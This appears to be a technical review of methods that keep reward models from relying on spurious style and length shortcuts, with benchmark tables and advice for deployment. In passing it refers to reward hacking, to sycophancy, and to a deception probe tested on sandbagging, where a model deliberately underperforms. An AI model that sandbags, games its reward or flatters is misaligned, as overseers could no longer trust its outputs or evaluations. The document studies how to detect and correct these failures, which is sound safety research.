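Preference data often can't show whether raters liked an answer's content or its style. If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can get 80% of pairs right by always choosing the longer answer. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary training can't always distinguish the two explanations. In its example, style and quality are perfectly correlated, which is the same problem as perfect aliasing in probes.

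The RRM method adds training pairs that include answers to other prompts. Suppose the prompt asks about a tenant's deposit, and the dataset also contains answers about bread and tides. Any answer about deposits is labeled better than the answer about bread, even if raters rejected that deposit answer in its original pair. The bread and tides answers are labeled a tie, however long or well formatted one of them is. A reward model that scores only style will get many of these pairs wrong. Adding these pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%.

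The weakness of the ties is that both answers are always off topic. Style still predicts which answer raters preferred in the original pairs, so a flexible network could learn to ignore style when both answers are off topic and keep using it everywhere else.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that also changes the content of on-topic answers. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answer to make one attribute better or worse. Crome pairs the rewrite with the original and labels the better version as preferred. It then places both original and rewritten pairs under unrelated questions and labels them as ties. It keeps only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

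RewardBench has a subset of difficult pairs called Chat-Hard, on which two of the three ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored below chance:

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.3% | 49.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues also trained pairwise models, which read both answers together, bringing the number of comparisons between Crome and RRM to six. Crome had the higher overall benchmark average in all six, but RRM did better on Chat-Hard in three. A developer worried about reversal could pick the wrong method by looking only at the average.

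The theory behind Crome assumes that a rewrite changes one attribute of quality without changing any other attribute or the style. Real rewrites break this assumption, since a clearer answer may also be longer. The ties on rewritten pairs are meant to cancel such side effects, but they have the same weakness as RRM's ties. Crome also takes its definition of quality from the language model. If that model treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the new pairs will train the reward model to do the same.

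### Nuisances that a developer can measure

If the developer can measure the shortcut in the training data, they can break its link to the target directly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, do this in two steps. The first gives each training example the weight

P(label)/P(label | nuisance)

In one version of the coloured digits, 90% of red images have the label 0, and the two labels are equally common overall. A red image labelled 0 gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a red image labelled 1 gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. After weighting, each label accounts for half of the total weight of the red images, so colour no longer predicts the label.

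This isn't enough when a feature mixes the nuisance with the label. Suppose one feature is Y + Z plus noise and another is Y − Z plus noise, where Y is the label and Z the nuisance. The first feature still predicts Y when Z is independent of Y. But if Z is close to −2Y in new data, the feature is close to −Y, so its sign reverses. The sum of the two features contains no Z, so a change in Z can't reverse its sign. The second step therefore trains a representation of the input to predict the label well, with a penalty whenever the label and the representation together carry information about the nuisance.

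Puli and colleagues tested the method, NuRD, on data where the link between nuisance and label flipped from 90% to 10%:

| Task | Ordinary training, familiar data | Ordinary training, flipped data | NuRD, familiar data | NuRD, flipped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Water birds and land birds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

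Chance is 50% in every row. NuRD repaired both reversals but scored about 15 percentage points lower on familiar data. For the X-rays, the shortcut was which hospital system an image came from. Puli and colleagues measured it using only the pixels around the edge of the image, outside the lungs, which suggests that a rough measurement of the shortcut can be enough. A second version of NuRD, which generates artificial images instead of weighting real ones, reached only 41% on the flipped X-rays.

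They also prove that a predictor meeting their conditions does at least as well as one that ignores the input, however the nuisance's link to the label changes. They measure this by the likelihood of the labels, not by accuracy. The proof requires every combination of nuisance and label to have some chance of occurring. If no red images had the label 1, for example, weighting could not help. If only 1% did, each of those images would need a weight of 50, and a few examples would dominate the fit.

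### Style corrections to a finished reward model

Some methods remove a measured bias without retraining. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes CIRM, which finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM replaces the activity of these neurons with their median values. The paper compares CIRM with two methods that correct only for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other uses regression to estimate the average score at each length and subtracts that.

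On *RM-Bench*, style favours the right answer in the Easy split and the wrong answer in the Hard split:

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B), none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
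| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

CIRM doesn't lose accuracy on Easy, but it barely changes accuracy on Hard, where both models stay below 50%. Length regression has a large effect that differs between the models. If we again split each score gap into a content part and a style part, style's effect on GRM falls from 0.61 standard deviations to 0.04, which is close to ideal. For FsfairX, it goes from 0.60 in favour of elaborate answers to 0.30 against them, so the model's 80% accuracy on Hard partly reflects a new bias towards short answers.

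Using regression to remove the effect of length from a score can overcorrect if better answers tend to be longer. Suppose quality and length each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.4, and the score equals quality plus 0.5 times length. The best linear prediction of the score from length is then 0.9 times length, of which 0.4 comes from the correlation between length and quality. Subtracting this prediction leaves quality minus 0.4 times length. The corrected score is uncorrelated with length across all answers, but it ranks the longer of two equally good answers lower.

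Which correction is best for training depends on whether the win rate is adjusted for length. The paper trained two language models on preferences labelled by each reward model. In all four combinations, the simple length penalty gave the highest length-adjusted win rate, but CIRM gave a higher unadjusted win rate than the length penalty.

### Several data sources or unlabelled new data

A developer who can't name the shortcut may still have data from several sources in which its strength varies. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tried on coloured digits, looks for a representation Φ for which one classifier is the best in every source at once. In practice it minimises

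average over sources of [error + λ × (slope of the error)²]

where the slope is the gradient of the error with respect to the classifier's weights. It is zero when no small change to the classifier would improve it for that source.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor if there are more sources than shortcut features. Otherwise, its solution relies on shortcuts.

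A signal can look stable even when it is built from unstable shortcuts. Suppose answers come from two websites and have two shortcut features, citations and length, with equal and independent noise. On the first site, a right answer raises the expected citation feature by 3 and the length feature by 1. On the second site, the figures are 1 and 3. Each feature's link to correctness varies between the sites, but their sum rises by 4 on both, so it looks stable. If both links later change sign, so does the sum's. A third site where the figures are 1 and 1 would reveal the instability, because the sum rises by only 2 there.

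The coloured digits were a favourable case, with two training sets and only one shortcut. A reward model could rely on far more style features than its developer has data sources. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimises the objective and almost matches the correct predictor on the training distribution, yet has close to zero accuracy when the shortcuts reverse. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but it does mean that a good value of the objective doesn't rule out reversal.

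*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabelled data from the new distribution. Its method, DIAL, trains a reward model on labelled source data while a second part of the network, the critic, estimates how far apart the internal representations of the source and new data are. Training adjusts the representations to reduce that distance, so that a boundary learned on the source data should also apply to the new data.

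DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% on a shift from English to three other languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% on a shift from tidy to noisy text. The ordinary reward models were already above chance in these tests, so the gains show protection against weakening, not reversal. In a synthetic task that comes closer to testing reversal, the model has to pick the odd one out among five foods, and a shortcut such as "not a fruit" works only on the source data. On new categories, the ordinary model did about as well as guessing, while DIAL learned the general rule.

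Wu and Choudhury describe how the method could fail if the categories swapped roles. Suppose the source sets contain four fruits and a vegetable, and the new sets contain four vegetables and a fruit. The network can match the two sets of representations and still use the rule "not a fruit", which gives a wrong answer on every new set. Matching the distributions doesn't ensure that good answers from one are represented near good answers from the other. Their bound on the error in new data assumes that one true reward function applies to both distributions, which excludes cases where the same answer changes from good to bad.

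### Changes to the representation or the training weights

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tries to remove features specific to the training data before fitting a deception probe. It starts with the top 100 principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For each component, a language model reads the eight training examples at either end, describes the difference and rates how well that difference would carry over to other settings. The method then fits the probe only on the 19 components that got the highest observed rating in both of two runs.

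Using the ratings raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports of insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A search that used labels from the new datasets reached 0.929 and 0.832, so the ratings gave most of that gain on insider trading and about a quarter of it on sandbagging. No probe started below chance, and the results cover one language model and one training dataset.

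One of the paper's comparisons used a probe built from the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the new data, with their weights fitted on the original data. On sandbagging, it scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Knowing which components carry the information is therefore not enough to prevent reversal, because their signs can differ between datasets.

*Patterning in Practice* changes the training data's weights instead. The method estimates each preference pair's susceptibility, which is how much the reward model's expected loss on a benchmark split would change if that pair counted for more. These estimates form a table χ with one row per split and one column per pair. The new weights are

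1 + α χ⁺d

where d lists the desired changes in loss, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ (it gives the smallest change in weights that would produce d if the effects simply added up) and α sets the strength. The main experiment asked for a higher loss on the Easy split and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs got negative weights, so the method swapped their labels before retraining.

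| Type of prompt | Easy, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

Overall accuracy on the Hard split rose from below chance to above it, but only accuracy on chat prompts showed that change. Accuracy on code and maths prompts stayed far below 50%. On the Easy split, accuracy on harmless requests that should be answered fell by 44 points.

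The paper traced this collapse to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. Because the preferred answers were much longer, the method had cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on Hard. Setting separate goals for each type of prompt also prevented most of the collapse, but it raised accuracy on Hard to only 52.6% and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because both the goals and the test came from *RM-Bench*.

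Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step of a finished reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of internal features. For each named attribute, such as length or confidence, the method estimates the covariance C between the features and the attribute. It then changes the weights *w* to

*w* − λ (*w*·C/C·C) C

Setting λ = 1 makes the new score uncorrelated with the attribute on the original data, but this risks overcorrecting, as length regression does. BiasReducer therefore sets λ separately for each attribute and limits how much the edit may reduce validation accuracy. For a new dataset, it selects edits by measuring which attributes most affect the scores there, which requires no labels.

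One of its tests contains only pairs from human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer:

| Reward model | Original | Fine-tuned with RRM's method | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 27.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 40.3% | 43.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 48.9% | 69.6% |
| Average | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

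BiasReducer improved every model, but only one of the four that started below chance ended above it. On *RM-Bench* Hard, where scores started higher, the average rose from 52.5% to 60.8% and both models that started below chance ended above it. Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two small language models with the edited Mistral reward model. The resulting models were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained with the original, and a language-model judge rated their quality as similar or better.

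### Does somebody have to know the shortcut in advance?

The main objection to all these methods is that they work only on shortcuts somebody has already found. NuRD needs a measurement of the nuisance, and CIRM and BiasReducer need a list of attributes. Invariant risk minimisation needs sources in which the link between shortcut and label varies. The weights in *Patterning in Practice* came from a benchmark whose designers had already set style against correctness. *HARVE* (2026), which also edits a reward model's final weights, needs example pairs for each kind of reward hacking it is meant to remove. A reversal that surprises the developer would probably involve a feature that nobody had identified beforehand.

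RRM and Crome partly answer the objection, since neither requires a list of shortcuts. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) goes further by using the reward model to find its own errors. The method generates a response with a language model trained on the preference data, choosing at each step a token that is likely under the language model but leads to a low reward. This should produce a good response with a low score. To produce bad responses with high scores, the method uses a second language model, trained on reversed preferences, and chooses likely tokens that lead to a high reward. It then keeps the responses that the reward model ranks wrongly and retrains the reward model on them with the correct labels.

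Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to 5% of the training pairs. They then changed test responses in four ways, by padding them or by repeating, capitalising or misspelling harmful words. On average, their reward model lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models or RRM did. The search was given none of these changes, so the result is good evidence that it can find weaknesses nobody has named.

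But the search relies on the language models to identify good responses correctly. If the first model had learned from the same data to treat confident answers as better, it would write confident wrong answers and the method would label them as good. Methods of this kind require knowledge of the target instead of knowledge of the shortcut. Human labels on the variants would supply that knowledge, and Pathmanathan and Huang note that their method allows for this.

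A second objection is that removing one bias can leave or strengthen another. The fall on harmless requests in *Patterning in Practice* and the new bias towards short answers after length regression are both examples. CIRM slightly lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, although paragraph breaks were one of the five features it was meant to neutralise. The best available reply is to test for side effects. For each type of prompt, a successful correction should narrow the accuracy gap between cases where style helps and cases where it hurts, without lowering accuracy where style is equal.

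### Measures for use

Because no method of building a signal covers unknown shortcuts, developers also need protection while the signal is in use.

**Refreshing labels.** Labels go out of date as training changes the model's answers. Wu and Choudhury adapted a reward model to the latest unlabelled answers after every pass of reinforcement learning, and the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model. But unlabelled answers can't reveal a change of sign, so each round should also include a few dozen new labels. Early stopping or a chi-squared penalty can limit how far the model moves between checks.

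**Combining signals.** According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), earlier work found that groups of reward models can slow reward hacking but not prevent it. Voting helps only if the signals don't all reverse together. Suppose three signals are each right 80% of the time, a reversed signal is right 20% of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent:

| Signals reversed | Accuracy of the majority vote |
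|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 70% |
| Two | 30% |
| All three | 10% |

When three signals vote and all three reverse, the vote is worse than any one of them. Reward models trained on the same preferences could easily reverse together, so developers should combine signals whose errors have different causes.

**Passing unfamiliar inputs to people** avoids relying on the signal where nobody has validated it. But those inputs have to be identified first, and both the signal's own confidence and novelty detectors can mislead. It's safer to send people the cases where different kinds of signal disagree, together with a random sample of the rest. The reviewers also need a way to judge the target that doesn't depend on the signal's score, so they should not see the score before they decide.

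A rule that automatically inverts the score whenever measured accuracy drops below 50% is unsafe when only part of the input space has reversed. Suppose a signal is right on 75% of familiar cases and 20% of a new kind. If the new kind grows to 60% of traffic, overall accuracy is 42% and the rule inverts every score. Accuracy then rises to 58% overall but falls to 25% on familiar cases. If the new kind later shrinks to 20% of traffic, the inverted signal is right only 36% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. An attacker could also trigger the inversion by sending many inputs of the new kind.

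Ignoring the score on the affected inputs is safer than inverting it. A developer who chooses at random or asks a person instead gives up the benefit of a correct inversion but avoids the harm of a mistaken one. Inverting the score for one kind of input makes sense only if fresh labels confirm that the score is reversed for that kind, the system can reliably recognise such inputs, and the developer keeps checking that the score is still reversed.
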